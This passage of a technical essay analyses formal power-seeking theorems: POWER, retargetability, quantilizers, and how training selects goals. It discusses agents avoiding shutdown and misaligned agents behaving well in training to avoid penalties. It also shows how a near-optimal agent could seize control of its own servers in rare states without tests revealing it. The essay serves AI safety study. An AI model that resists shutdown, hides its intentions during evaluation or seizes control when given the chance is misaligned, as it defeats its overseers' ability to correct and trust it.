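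"Random" is also ambiguous. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish picking a random outcome and steering toward it from taking random actions and ending up wherever they lead. Random actions are more likely to end in outcomes that many action sequences reach. If a mistake is much more likely to lead to shutdown than away from it, an agent that makes unsystematic mistakes will shut down more often than we would expect from counting outcomes.

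### An agent that cannot find its best options

An agent can also fall short of optimal behavior because it doesn't know how to reach some outcomes. Turner and colleagues work through a case of this in an appendix to the 2021 paper. Their motivating example is a lottery, where some policy has you buy the winning ticket, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win.

In their environment, an agent starts at a junction with 10^(10^10) available actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half the actions lead to one permanent outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third outcome, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. The right side tends to have more POWER because it has more outcomes, but an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the third or fourth.

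Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for such an agent. It replaces the best possible policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually follow, and averages the resulting value over goals as before. They then compare three stages of learning. With uniform rewards and a discount rate at its limit of 1, the values are:

| What the agent knows | At the junction | On the left | On the right |
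|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

In the middle row, the agent does better on the left, where it can choose between two outcomes, than on the right, where it can reach only one. Ordinary POWER is higher on the right. An optimal agent goes right for 3/5 of reward functions, because three of the five outcomes are there, while the agent that has not found the rare actions goes right for only 1/3.

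Despite the reversal, this agent's shortfall from the junction is modest, at 5/6 − 3/4, or about 0.08 per step averaged over goals, and for 3/5 of goals it loses nothing. This is consistent with the result that POWER comparisons hold under small errors, because that result requires the agent to be ε-optimal at every state for every reward function. This agent does not meet that requirement, since its average shortfall on the right side is 1/4 and it gets no reward there when the goal rewards only one of the hidden outcomes. Being close to optimal on average across goals therefore does not guarantee that an agent seeks power in the same direction as an optimal agent.

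The same kind of ignorance can undo the tendency to avoid shutdown. If there are 99 alternatives but the agent can find only two of them, it will shut down for a third of reward functions instead of 1%. An agent that knows no alternative will shut down whatever its goal. Ignorance can make shutdown more or less likely, depending on which outcomes are hard to find, and an agent that could not find the shutdown option would never choose it.

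The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which rewards are rare and traps are common, is a less contrived example. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to train agents that leave the first room. Far more final screens are possible outside that room than inside it, so for most ways of assigning rewards to screens, an optimal agent would leave. Rewards outside the room can't influence a DQN agent's training if the agent never reaches them, so it stays. An algorithm that explored better could produce agents that leave under the same reward functions, so Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to become stronger as training methods improve.

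## Retargetability, a condition that does not require optimality

An agent can be nearly optimal and still shut down far more often than an optimal agent if its small errors all favor shutdown. An agent that is terrible at earning reward can also avoid shutdown exactly as often as an optimal one. It may therefore be a mistake to restrict how far an agent's reward falls short of optimal. Turner and Tadepalli allow any shortfall and instead restrict how the agent's choices change when its goal changes.

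### The definitions and the counting proof

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" compares two groups of outcomes, A and B. In its Pac-Man example, A contains only death, and B contains eating a cherry and eating an apple, which both require staying alive. A decision procedure takes a parameter θ, usually a reward or utility function, and produces the probabilities p(A | θ) and p(B | θ) that the agent ends up in A and in B, respectively. A parameter favors whichever group gets the higher probability. Parameters have orbits just as reward functions do.

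By Definition 3.3, a procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if one fixed permutation φ turns every parameter that favors A into one that favors B:

p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ), for every θ.

The definition requires nothing of parameters that already favor B. An agent that ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random qualifies, because it never favors death over the two fruits combined. An agent that survives under every parameter also qualifies. The definition excludes agents that still favor A after the permutation, such as the agent that always dies.

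The parameter need not describe a goal. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent that receives a whole number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with 2 moves the agent from death to survival, and so does swapping 1 with 3, 4, 5 or 6. Definition 3.5 covers such cases. A procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

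- Each permutation turns every parameter in the orbit that favors A into one that favors B.
- The permuted parameters are ones the procedure can actually receive.
- Two different permutations never send parameters that favor A to the same place.

By Theorem 3.6, at least n times as many parameters in every orbit then favor B as favor A. The proof extends the swapping argument for optimal agents without using reward, value or optimality. If k parameters in an orbit favor A, each of the n permutations sends them to k different parameters that favor B. These groups of k don't overlap, so at least nk parameters favor B. The numbered agent has k = 1 and n = 5, so it survives for five numbers out of six.

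Turner and Tadepalli's quantitative result can fail without the condition about overlap. They show this with a function like the following. Suppose the parameter is an ordering of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and an agent dies for (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1) but survives for the other three orderings. Swapping the first two entries turns every deadly ordering into a safe one, and so does swapping the first and last. But both swaps produce the same three safe orderings, so the agent survives for only half of the orbit, not two thirds.

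The factor n also resolves whether having many more options makes the tendency proportionally stronger, which the 2021 power-seeking paper left open. That paper proved only that at least half of each orbit favors the larger set. In one of its small environments, with four states where the agent can stay forever, the newer theorem raises the guaranteed share of each orbit that avoids a given one of those states from one half to three quarters. The guarantee is less than proportional when the groups don't divide evenly. If A has two outcomes and B has three, the theorem guarantees only a ratio of 1 to 1, and Turner and Tadepalli leave the natural ratio of 3 to 2 as a conjecture.

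### Rules that depend only on expected utility

Theorem A.13 gives a large class of procedures that satisfy Definition 3.5, which takes work to check directly. Suppose the agent chooses from a set C of options, each of which leads to outcomes with certain probabilities. Its rule is determined by expected utility if the probability of choosing from a group of options depends only on the expected utilities of the options in that group and in C. If group B contains n copies of group A, and the swaps that produce the copies leave C unchanged, then in each orbit every such rule favors B over A for at least n times as many utility functions as it favors A over B.

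The reason is that renaming the options and rearranging the utilities to match leaves every expected utility unchanged. Let φ be a swap that turns A into a copy φA inside B, and let u be a utility function that favors A. Then

p(A | φu) = p(φA | u) ≤ p(B | u) < p(A | u) = p(φA | φu) ≤ p(B | φu).

The two equalities hold because of the renaming, and the two weak inequalities hold because φA is part of B. Comparing the left and right ends shows that φu favors B.

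Proposition A.11 lists rules that qualify. The table applies six of them to Pac-Man with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned to death, the cherry and the apple in six ways. Turner and Tadepalli report the results for maximizing, minimizing, Boltzmann choice and satisficing, and the other two rows follow from the rules' definitions.

| Rule | How the agent chooses | Favors survival | Tie | Favors death |
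|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | Takes the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimizing | Takes the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann choice, temperature 1 | Picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Best of two | Draws twice at random, possibly getting the same outcome, and takes the better | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficing, threshold 3 | Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
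| Quantilizing, top half | Ranks the outcomes by utility and samples from the top half of the probability | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The Boltzmann agent picks the outcome worth 10 about 99.3% of the time and the one worth 5 about 0.7% of the time. The best-of-two agent gets the best outcome 5 times in 9, the middle one 3 times and the worst once. The quantilizer picks the best outcome with probability 2/3 and the middle one with probability 1/3. All three agents put more than half their probability on the best outcome, so they favor death only when death is the best outcome.

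In their caption, Turner and Tadepalli state that two thirds of the arrangements give survival a strictly higher probability under every rule they show, but this is wrong for satisficing. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 both pass. In the two arrangements where death is worth 0, the agent chooses between two fruits and survives. In the other four, death and one fruit pass, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. The theorem still holds because it compares only the arrangements that strictly favor one side. It requires at least twice as many to favor survival as favor death, and here two favor survival and none favor death.

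Averaged over the six arrangements, however, every rule in the table chooses death with probability exactly 1/3. Any rule determined by expected utility must do so here, because death takes each of the three utilities equally often. Satisficing, or quantilizing over equally weighted outcomes, therefore does not change how often an agent avoids shutdown, averaged over rearrangements of its goal. Mixing such rules doesn't help either, since the choice probabilities of an agent that flips a coin between Boltzmann choice and satisficing still depend only on expected utilities. This matters for proposals to make agents safer by having them optimize less, such as the quantilizers Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as an alternative to maximizers.

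### How a one-point bias can reverse the count

The ties under satisficing make the result fragile. Suppose the satisficer picks death 51% of the time whenever death passes the threshold. It then favors death in four of the six arrangements and survival in two, the reverse of the ratio for a maximizer.

The rule is no longer determined by expected utility, because swapping the utilities of death and a fruit no longer swaps their probabilities. Theorem A.13 therefore doesn't cover it. The rule also isn't retargetable from death to survival, since no permutation can map four parameters to two different ones. But the biased and unbiased satisficers both earn an average utility of 7.5 across the six arrangements, so near-optimality on average across goals cannot explain why only one has the tendency.

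The average probability of death rises only from 33.3% to 34%. The reversal happens because arrangements are counted by which side they favor, however slightly. A claim that an agent "tends to" survive can mean that survival is more likely than not for most goals, or that it is more likely on average across goals, and only the first claim is this sensitive to bias.

A bias this small can reverse the majority only when there are few alternatives. Suppose all utilities are different, there are n fruits besides death, and k of the n + 1 outcomes pass the threshold. Death then passes in k/(n + 1) of the arrangements. For death to be the favorite in most arrangements, this share must exceed one half, and the agent must choose death more than half the time when it passes. An unbiased satisficer would choose it 1/k of the time. With nine fruits and two acceptable outcomes, the 51% habit makes death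 the favorite in only 20% of arrangements, which breaks the theorem's 9 to 1 ratio but leaves survival ahead by 4 to 1. If six outcomes are acceptable, death passes in 60% of arrangements, but the agent's chance of picking it when it passes would have to rise from 1/6 to more than 1/2 to reverse the tendency.

Counting majorities can also produce cycles, as it does in elections. Suppose three parameters in an orbit give outcomes X, Y and Z the following probabilities:

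| Parameter | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| θ₂ | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| θ₃ | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Two of the three parameters make X more likely than Y, two make Y more likely than Z, and two make Z more likely than X. The relation "most parameters favor" can therefore form a cycle, so it does not always rank outcomes consistently. Average probabilities cannot form a cycle, and here they are all 1/3. Turner and Tadepalli prove only a limited form of transitivity for their relation.

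Quantilizers can have a much larger bias. A quantilizer samples from the best options in a base distribution, as ranked by its utility function, and Proposition A.11 assumes that this distribution is uniform. Suppose instead that the base distribution gives death 60% and each fruit 20%, and that the agent samples from the top half. The agent always dies if death ranks first, dies 60% of the time if death ranks second, and 20% of the time if death ranks last. Death is then the most likely outcome in four of the six possible rankings, and the average probability of death is 60%.

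Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the tendency survives as long as the base gives every outcome in B at least as much weight as every outcome in A. The conjecture holds in the Pac-Man case with three different utilities. Any fruit that ranks above death has at least as much weight as death, so death can be the most likely outcome only if it ranks first, which happens in two of the six arrangements. A quantilizer whose base came from records of people who usually allow shutdown would not meet the conjecture's condition. Any safety it had would come from the base distribution rather than the mild optimization.

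### Reaching outcomes and earning reward

Proposition A.11 is about agents that choose an outcome from a list and then bring it about. A trained agent, however, has to discover which outcomes it can bring about. Turner and Tadepalli explore this difference using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the DQN algorithm fails to leave the first room.

They begin with the agent's first move, for which it has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose that the agent will die unless it goes down the ladder. An agent that only maximizes the reward for its immediate action takes one of the other four actions, and dies, under four fifths of the ways of arranging those rewards. An agent that maximizes the reward of where it ends up goes down under most arrangements, because most outcomes require being alive. Retargetability therefore predicts that the agent will usually die if its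 parameter assigns rewards to actions, but usually survive this move if its parameter assigns them to outcomes. They describe retargetability over actions as less concerning, but also less useful in practice.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider an agent that has to learn which of the five actions has the highest reward. On each of 100 trials it usually takes the action with the highest estimated reward, but with probability ε it tries one of the others at random. After training it always takes the action with the highest estimate. They argue that this learner will almost certainly have tried the best action, and conclude that it is 4-retargetable away from "down". They bound the chance of missing that action by (1 − ε/4)^100, which is 8% if ε is 0.1 but 78% if ε is 0.01, so the argument works only with enough exploration.

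With too little exploration, the tendency can reverse. Suppose ε is 0.01, the learner starts by going down, and its initial estimates for the other actions are lower than any possible reward. It keeps going down unless it happens to try something better. If two actions are better than "down", there is about a 61% chance that it tries neither, and if three are better, about a 47% chance that it tries none. The learner is therefore more likely than not to settle on "down" whenever "down" ranks among the best three of the five actions, which holds for 60% of reward arrangements. A learner that explored thoroughly would settle on "down" for only 20%.

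The same problem explains DQN's failure in the full game. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the agent earns a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch and amulet it holds at the end of an episode. The parameter is then a list of four weights, and permuting them changes which items earn the most reward. They infer from a published score of zero that DQN never picks up even the first key, so permuting the weights cannot change its training or get the agent out of the room.

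An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would also find a sword. If it trained an agent to stay in the first room under some set of distinct, positive weights, the key's weight would have to be higher than the sword's, and swapping the two weights would make the agent leave to get the sword. A perfect maximizer would leave the room under any positive weights, because it could end the episode with both items. The paper predicts even stronger retargetability from Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards. It excludes the case where all four weights are zero, because permuting them changes nothing and agents trained without a reward signal tend to stay where they started.

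Retargetability requires competence at reaching outcomes, which is different from closeness to optimal reward. A minimizer earns the lowest reward available, but it is retargetable because it can bring about whichever outcome ranks lowest. A training procedure can also produce optimal behavior without being retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli imagine giving an agent a reward of 1 in the game's initial state and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable training procedure will produce an agent that stays put, which is exactly optimal. If they move the reward to the state where the player wins, a weak procedure will still produce an agent that never gets there, so we can't infer from its perfect score on the original goal how it will respond to a new one.

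Thorstad criticizes the 2021 theorems and expects many of his objections to carry over to the retargetability paper, which he counts among those that build on them. The Dreamland objection does carry over, since n still depends on how finely the modeler divides up the outcomes. But Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Retargetability comes closer to the second claim, because it concerns what a procedure does rather than what would be best for its goal.

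The retargetability theorem does not show how far an agent would go to gain power. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument that AI will disempower humanity requires agents that pursue power to an extreme degree, and counting the utility functions that favor survival in Pac-Man does not measure that degree. Turner and Tadepalli say that their own step from the theorem to agents that would take power from people is speculation.

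### Procedures that approach a retargetable one

Most real procedures stop before they reach the ideal they approximate. Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider a sequence of procedures p₁, p₂, … whose probabilities for each parameter approach those of a limiting procedure p. If p favors B over A by a ratio of n to 1 in every orbit, they expect that "under rather mild conditions" every procedure after some step T will too. They do not prove this or specify the conditions.

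The conjecture is easy to prove for a single orbit without ties. If p gives B a strictly higher probability than A for some parameter, then p_t eventually does too, because its probabilities converge to those of p. The same holds for parameters that favor A. An orbit contains finitely many parameters, so for all large enough t, p_t and p agree on which of A and B is more probable for every parameter in the orbit. The ratio of parameters favoring B to those favoring A is then the same for both.

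The margin determines how long this takes. The paper's example is value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates each state's estimated value from the estimates for the states that follow it. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ. In the four-door hallway, with rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 and γ at 0.9, the best door beats the second best by 0.9 in value, so each door's estimated value must be accurate to within 0.45 to guarantee the right choice. If the initial estimates for the rooms are off by at most 10, 29 sweeps are enough for every arrangement of these rewards. If the two highest rewards were 0.8 and 0.79, the margin would be ten times smaller, but 51 sweeps would be enough because the error shrinks exponentially.

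The conjecture can fail when there are ties. One counterexample is a Pac-Man satisficer that, at step t, picks death with probability 1/2 + 1/t whenever death passes the threshold of 3. Its probabilities approach those of the unbiased satisficer, which has the tendency to survive in the theorem's sense. But at every step from the second onward, death is more likely than survival in four of the six arrangements. So there is no step T after which the tendency holds, and the "mild conditions" must rule out ties or control how the procedure breaks them.

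Even without ties in the limit, there may be no single step after which the result holds for every goal. Suppose an agent at step t overrates death by 1/t and otherwise maximizes utility. For any utility function with three different values, it eventually behaves like a perfect maximizer. But at every step, some utility functions have their two highest values less than 1/t apart. For all of these, the agent chooses death in at least four of the six arrangements. So a result that must hold in every orbit at once fails at every finite step. If the utilities are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, about 3% of utility functions still have the reversed tendency at step 100, and about 0.3% at step 1,000.

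## Whether training selects goals the way the theorems count them

Retargetability describes how a training procedure would respond to many different reward functions. In practice, a developer chooses one training setup, and the agent gets whatever goals that setup produces. The theorems' counts can therefore be read as probabilities only if training is about equally likely to produce each version of a goal.

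Even if most versions of a goal would make an agent avoid shutdown, the trained agent can be likely to accept it, because training may produce some versions more often than others. Suppose an orbit contains n versions that make the agent avoid shutdown for each version that makes it accept. If training is w times as likely to produce each accepting version as each avoiding one, the agent accepts shutdown with probability w/(w + n). With n = 9, that is 10% when w is 1, half when w is 9 and 92% when w is 100. The agent is more likely to avoid shutdown than accept it only while w is below n, so n determines how much bias in goal selection the conclusion can tolerate, much as the margin determines how much error in choice it can tolerate.

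Thorstad argued in 2024 that nothing in the theorems limits this bias. An agent acts on the goals it has, so a permuted goal matters only if the agent could easily have had that goal instead. That depends on the agent's designers, and the theorems assume almost nothing about them. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doubts that a different upbringing could easily have reversed those values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime has the highest value in three quarters of the permutations, but he is no more likely to commit one.

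In that example, w is very large because almost any upbringing teaches people not to rob old ladies. It is less clear what training teaches about situations it never included.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue that something like the equal count holds in such situations. They divide states by whether the agent visits them during training. They model a goal as a reward function and call it compatible with training if, in every visited state, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under it.

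Many goals can fit the same training data. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned reward by reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks uniformly at random among the goals compatible with the rewards the agent received. They then place the agent in a state it has never visited, where one action certainly shuts it down and the others lead to more new states. Suppose it can reach n new rooms and stay in any of them forever. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and a new room does not change the rewards the agent received in training, since it visited neither. For each compatible goal that makes shutdown best, these swaps therefore give n other compatible goals that do not,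 so the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals.

The paper's stated simplifying assumptions are that the agent learns a goal, the environment is finite, rewards are not negative, the discount rate γ is high, and the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

The swap also requires that no action available in training leads to the unvisited rooms. Otherwise, the agent's choice not to go there is evidence about its goals. Suppose the training hallway had a door to the yard, and the agent always chose the workshop instead. Every compatible goal then ranks the workshop at least as high as the yard. If the agent later has to choose between the yard and shutdown, and can collect the reward for either forever, it prefers shutdown under two of the three compatible rankings of workshop, yard and shutdown.

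The uniform draw is harder to defend. A goal drawn this way assigns rewards to unvisited states regardless of what the agent learned, so it would send a CoinRun agent to arbitrary places in an unfamiliar level. The real agent instead kept heading for the end of the level. Training evidently favored a goal that extended a pattern from familiar levels to new ones, and such a bias can raise or lower w, depending on the pattern.

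Some researchers expect the bias to favor power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with misaligned goals would behave well in training to avoid penalties, and that the resulting high reward would reinforce those goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the opposite possibility, that it may not be very hard to train unintended power-seeking out of systems if developers try, which evolution never did with humans. The report still expects power-seeking incentives to show up by default in strategic agents with problematic objectives. Counting permutations cannot settle these arguments because they are about how training shapes goals.

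### Where optimality enters the proof

Krakovna and Kramar use optimality twice, first to define which goals are compatible with the agent's training behavior and then to predict its choice in the new situation. The definition can allow near-optimal behavior. If the agent's training behavior only had to come within ε of the best under a goal, more goals would be compatible, but swapping the rewards of states cut off from training would still not change how well each goal fits that behavior.

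The prediction depends on how the model treats shutdown. In the 2021 theorems, an agent that shuts down keeps collecting shutdown's reward forever. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, it collects that reward once, while an agent in a room collects the room's reward at every step. At γ = 0.99, staying in a room counts for 100 times as much as a single visit. The table applies both conventions to rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with the agent always making the same choice and ε measured per step.

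| New rooms | Shutdown's reward | Optimal agent avoids shutdown | Agent within 0.1 of optimal must avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats forever | 50% | 40.5% |
| 1 | Comes once | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| 2 | Repeats forever | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| 2 | Comes once | over 99.9% | 98.9% |

The n/(n + 1) guarantee is a lower bound, and the true share is far above it when the reward comes once. The conclusion also tolerates much more error, because of the modeling choice rather than the number of rooms. The choice has this effect only because rewards cannot be negative. If they ranged from −1 to 1, an agent with one room available would shut down for half of all goals, since leaving a bad room early would be worth a lot.

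This version of the result also does not extend to agents that minimize reward. A minimizer survives Pac-Man as often as a maximizer does, but in this model it would choose shutdown over a single room for 99.5% of goals, because shutdown gives it one small reward, the least it can get.

### Turner's reassessment

Krakovna and Kramar distinguish the learned goal from the training reward, citing Turner's argument that a trained agent need not pursue the reward function used to train it. Turner now thinks his early work mistakenly assumed that it would. He thinks the 2021 paper makes this mistake strongly, and the retargetability paper less so because it covers utility functions and learned policies. He sees retargetability as the mechanism behind the earlier results, and thinks the retargetability paper has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. He considers the theorems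 informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function, but has come to think that the usual worries about utility maximization are subtly misguided.

The title of Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024) suggests that his doubts by then went well beyond his own theorems ("x-risk" means existential risk).

To apply retargetability to trained networks, we would need to know that changing the reward changes the learned goal. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that it does, just as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities. They permute the rewards a developer might set, while Krakovna and Kramar permute the goals an agent might learn from one fixed reward. A developer can avoid the bad rewards by choosing carefully, but this does not rule out the bad goals, because the learned goals differ only in states that training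 never reached.

### What follows from knowing nothing about the goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a rational agent if its goals were random. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent and assigns a random score to how much it wants each "world", meaning each complete way things could turn out. The scores are independent of each other, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. In a one-off choice between any two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one.

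This is consistent with the counting theorems, because Gallow compares single acts and the theorems add up all the acts that keep the agent running. In the four-door hallway, an agent with random goals is no more likely to prefer the workshop to shutdown than the reverse. It avoids shutdown three times out of four because three of the doors lead elsewhere.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely to be chosen than others. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages over many worlds tend to be moderate. Gallow proves that, if the worlds' utilities follow a normal distribution, an act is more likely to be best the more certain its outcome is. He measures this certainty by the square root of the sum of the act's squared outcome probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely ones.

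The effect can favor shutdown. Suppose shutdown leads to one world for certain, and each of nine other acts leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, with no world shared between acts. The agent then shuts down about 24% of the time, compared with 10% if every act had a certain outcome. Gallow notes that for a novel and disruptive agent, staying alive may leave more to chance than dying.

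For sequences of choices, Gallow finds biases toward keeping one's current desires and toward acts that allow more choices later. He does not find a general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to the case for catastrophe. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the first bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

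Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that most goals favor power. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that permuting its utilities leaves their probability unchanged, as in an orbit. He also assumes that no pattern of utilities is impossible and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He does not require the utilities to be independent of each other.

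Tarsney measures a position's power by the lotteries over final outcomes that the agent can bring about from it. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, since an agent that stays alive and does nothing may get about the same lottery as if it had died. But the tendency can be very weak, and the way the agent breaks ties can reverse it. If the extra lotteries are strictly better for only 10% of goals, and the agent breaks ties in favor of the position with fewer lotteries 60% of the time, it picks the position with more lotteries only 46% of the time.

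The choice is almost certain under a stronger condition, that the better position improves on the other in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. The agent can then always shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, but the gain can be small. If it can shift one percentage point from its worst outcome, worth 0, to its best, worth 1, it gains 0.01, so an agent that errs by more than that may pass up the opportunity.

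Most real choices trade some options for others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict them. In one of his examples, an agent in position A can eliminate one of four possible outcomes, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| The agent's utilities | Value of A | Value of B |
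|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A to avoid its one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please chooses B. Permuting the utilities never turns one kind into the other, so we need to know which kind of utility function training tends to produce.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, which no agent of this kind would rank below anything else. An agent that expects 0.6 without seeking power would gain 0.4 from absolute power, but it would still decline a bid that had less than a 60% chance of success and would leave it with 0 on failure. So Tarsney expects the thesis to predict behavior better for agents with a good chance of near-total control than for agents in a world of many competing powers. He doesn't argue that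 the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

### From seeking options to catastrophe

The case for catastrophe requires an extreme pursuit of power, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His 2026 paper argues that no leading defense shows that such pursuit is likely across a wide range of intelligent agents.

Thorstad thinks the theorems fall short because they concern avoiding shutdown. That helps explain how an agent that already wants to take over could resist being stopped, but not why it would want to take over. He had also objected in 2024 that the agents in the models are wise enough to overpower humanity but have a very simple psychology, with little or no moral understanding.

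According to the informal defense, developers will deploy misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that people would not want them to have. Thorstad replies that, by this definition, an agent would be misaligned if it valued human consumption of green tea slightly too highly. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed the harm. He grants that training can produce unintended goals. For example, an agent that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he points out that many such examples involve very simple systems.

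As evidence that language models are different, Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is decent evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but weak evidence about what an agent would do with real opportunities, because an agent that behaves well only while it expects penalties would give the same answer.

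Tarsney also suggests that Thorstad sets the bar too high for practical purposes, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about, whatever most agents do. Thorstad could reply that the 50% figure also needs support, which an equal count of permutations does not provide.

### What a test on trained models would have to vary

Experiments on trained agents can replace some of these assumptions if they vary the same parameter the theorems vary, such as the reward. The CoinRun experiments moved the coin but kept the training reward fixed. They show that training can select an unintended goal, but not how the agent's choices would have changed under a different reward. Likewise, if a language model resists shutdown in most trials while working on one task, we learn the probability of avoidance for only one parameter, while the theorems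 make claims about a whole orbit of parameters.

A direct test would train a fresh copy of the agent under each arrangement of the rewards and then offer every copy the same choice. With shutdown and two other outcomes, there are six arrangements, and the retargetability theorem predicts that at least twice as many copies will favor staying on as favor shutdown. If all six stayed on, that would fit the prediction but could reflect a fixed habit learned from the training data. The two copies trained with shutdown as the highest-reward outcome are the informative ones. If they shut down, the training procedure can steer agents toward shutdown as well as away from it. If they stay on, the cause is a bias in the procedure, and counting reward functions does not explain it.

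Experimenters can run an easier version without changing the model, by permuting the goals in its instructions. This measures how the model's behavior depends on its instructions, but not how training turns a reward into a goal, the step that Turner and Tadepalli leave as a conjecture.

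## Near-optimal on typical inputs, unconstrained in rare states

Tests like these show how an agent responds to the situations experimenters put it in. An agent can do almost perfectly in ordinary situations and behave very differently when it gets a rare chance to gain power. It can still be nearly optimal on average if the chance is rare enough and mishandling it doesn't reduce the agent's reward too much.

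### How an average weights each state

The performance difference lemma makes this exact by splitting an agent's shortfall into contributions from each state. Because the loss from an action assumes optimal behavior afterward, the shortfall from a starting state s₀ is the loss from the first action, a₀, plus γ times the shortfall from the next state, s₁:

shortfall(s₀) = E[loss(s₀, a₀) + γ × shortfall(s₁)].

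The same equation holds at s₁, s₂ and every later state. Substituting each one into the one before gives

shortfall(s₀) = E[loss(s₀, a₀) + γ loss(s₁, a₁) + γ² loss(s₂, a₂) + …] = Σ f(s) × loss(s),

where f(s) is the visit distribution's entry for s, and loss(s) is the average loss from the actions the agent takes there. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version that compares any two policies.

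Suppose an agent's work comes in episodes, each a single run of a task, with no discounting within an episode. The agent reaches a certain state with probability p, at most once per episode, and loses Δ there by not taking the best action. If it is within ε of optimal on average, then p × Δ is at most ε. This is because the average shortfall is the sum of the expected losses across all states, and no loss is negative, so no single term can exceed the total.

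For example, suppose an optimal agent gets a return of 1 in every episode. One episode in a million leads to a state where the wrong action reduces the return by 1,000. An agent that always takes the wrong action there, but acts optimally everywhere else, loses 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001 per episode on average, so its average return is 99.9% of optimal.

The same allowance can cover many states. An agent within 0.001 of optimal could lose 1 unit of return in each of a thousand states if it reached each one once in a million episodes. Discounting also reduces a state's weight. At γ = 0.99, a state that the agent always reaches, but only after about 1,375 steps, has a weight of about one in a million.

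### A rare chance to gain power

Suppose an agent enters the four-door hallway in one episode in a million. Choosing shutdown there loses 2.7 in value, which lowers its average per episode by only 0.0000027. Choosing the library, the worst door, lowers the average by 0.0000054. An agent within 0.001 of optimal on average could therefore take any door. An optimal agent avoids shutdown for three quarters of the arrangements of the four rewards, but this agent might avoid it for all of them or for none.

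Good test results are no better evidence that an agent would decline power. Suppose the wrong action in the example with the loss of 1,000 is to seize control of the servers the agent runs on. An agent that does this at every opportunity still scores 99.9%. There is a 99% chance that no opportunity comes up in 10,000 test episodes, in which case the agent's record is identical to that of an agent that always declines.

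This freedom covers only opportunities that the agent cannot bring about for itself. Suppose instead that control would raise its return by 1,000, and that it could gain control in any episode by looking for a way. An agent that never looks gives up 1,000 per episode, and because it makes this choice in a common state, it is far from optimal on average. The power-seeking conclusions can therefore apply to agents that are near-optimal on average if they can gain power in any episode. Testers may still judge an agent that never looks to be near-optimal, because they rarely know the best achievable score and usually compare the agent with other agents or with people.

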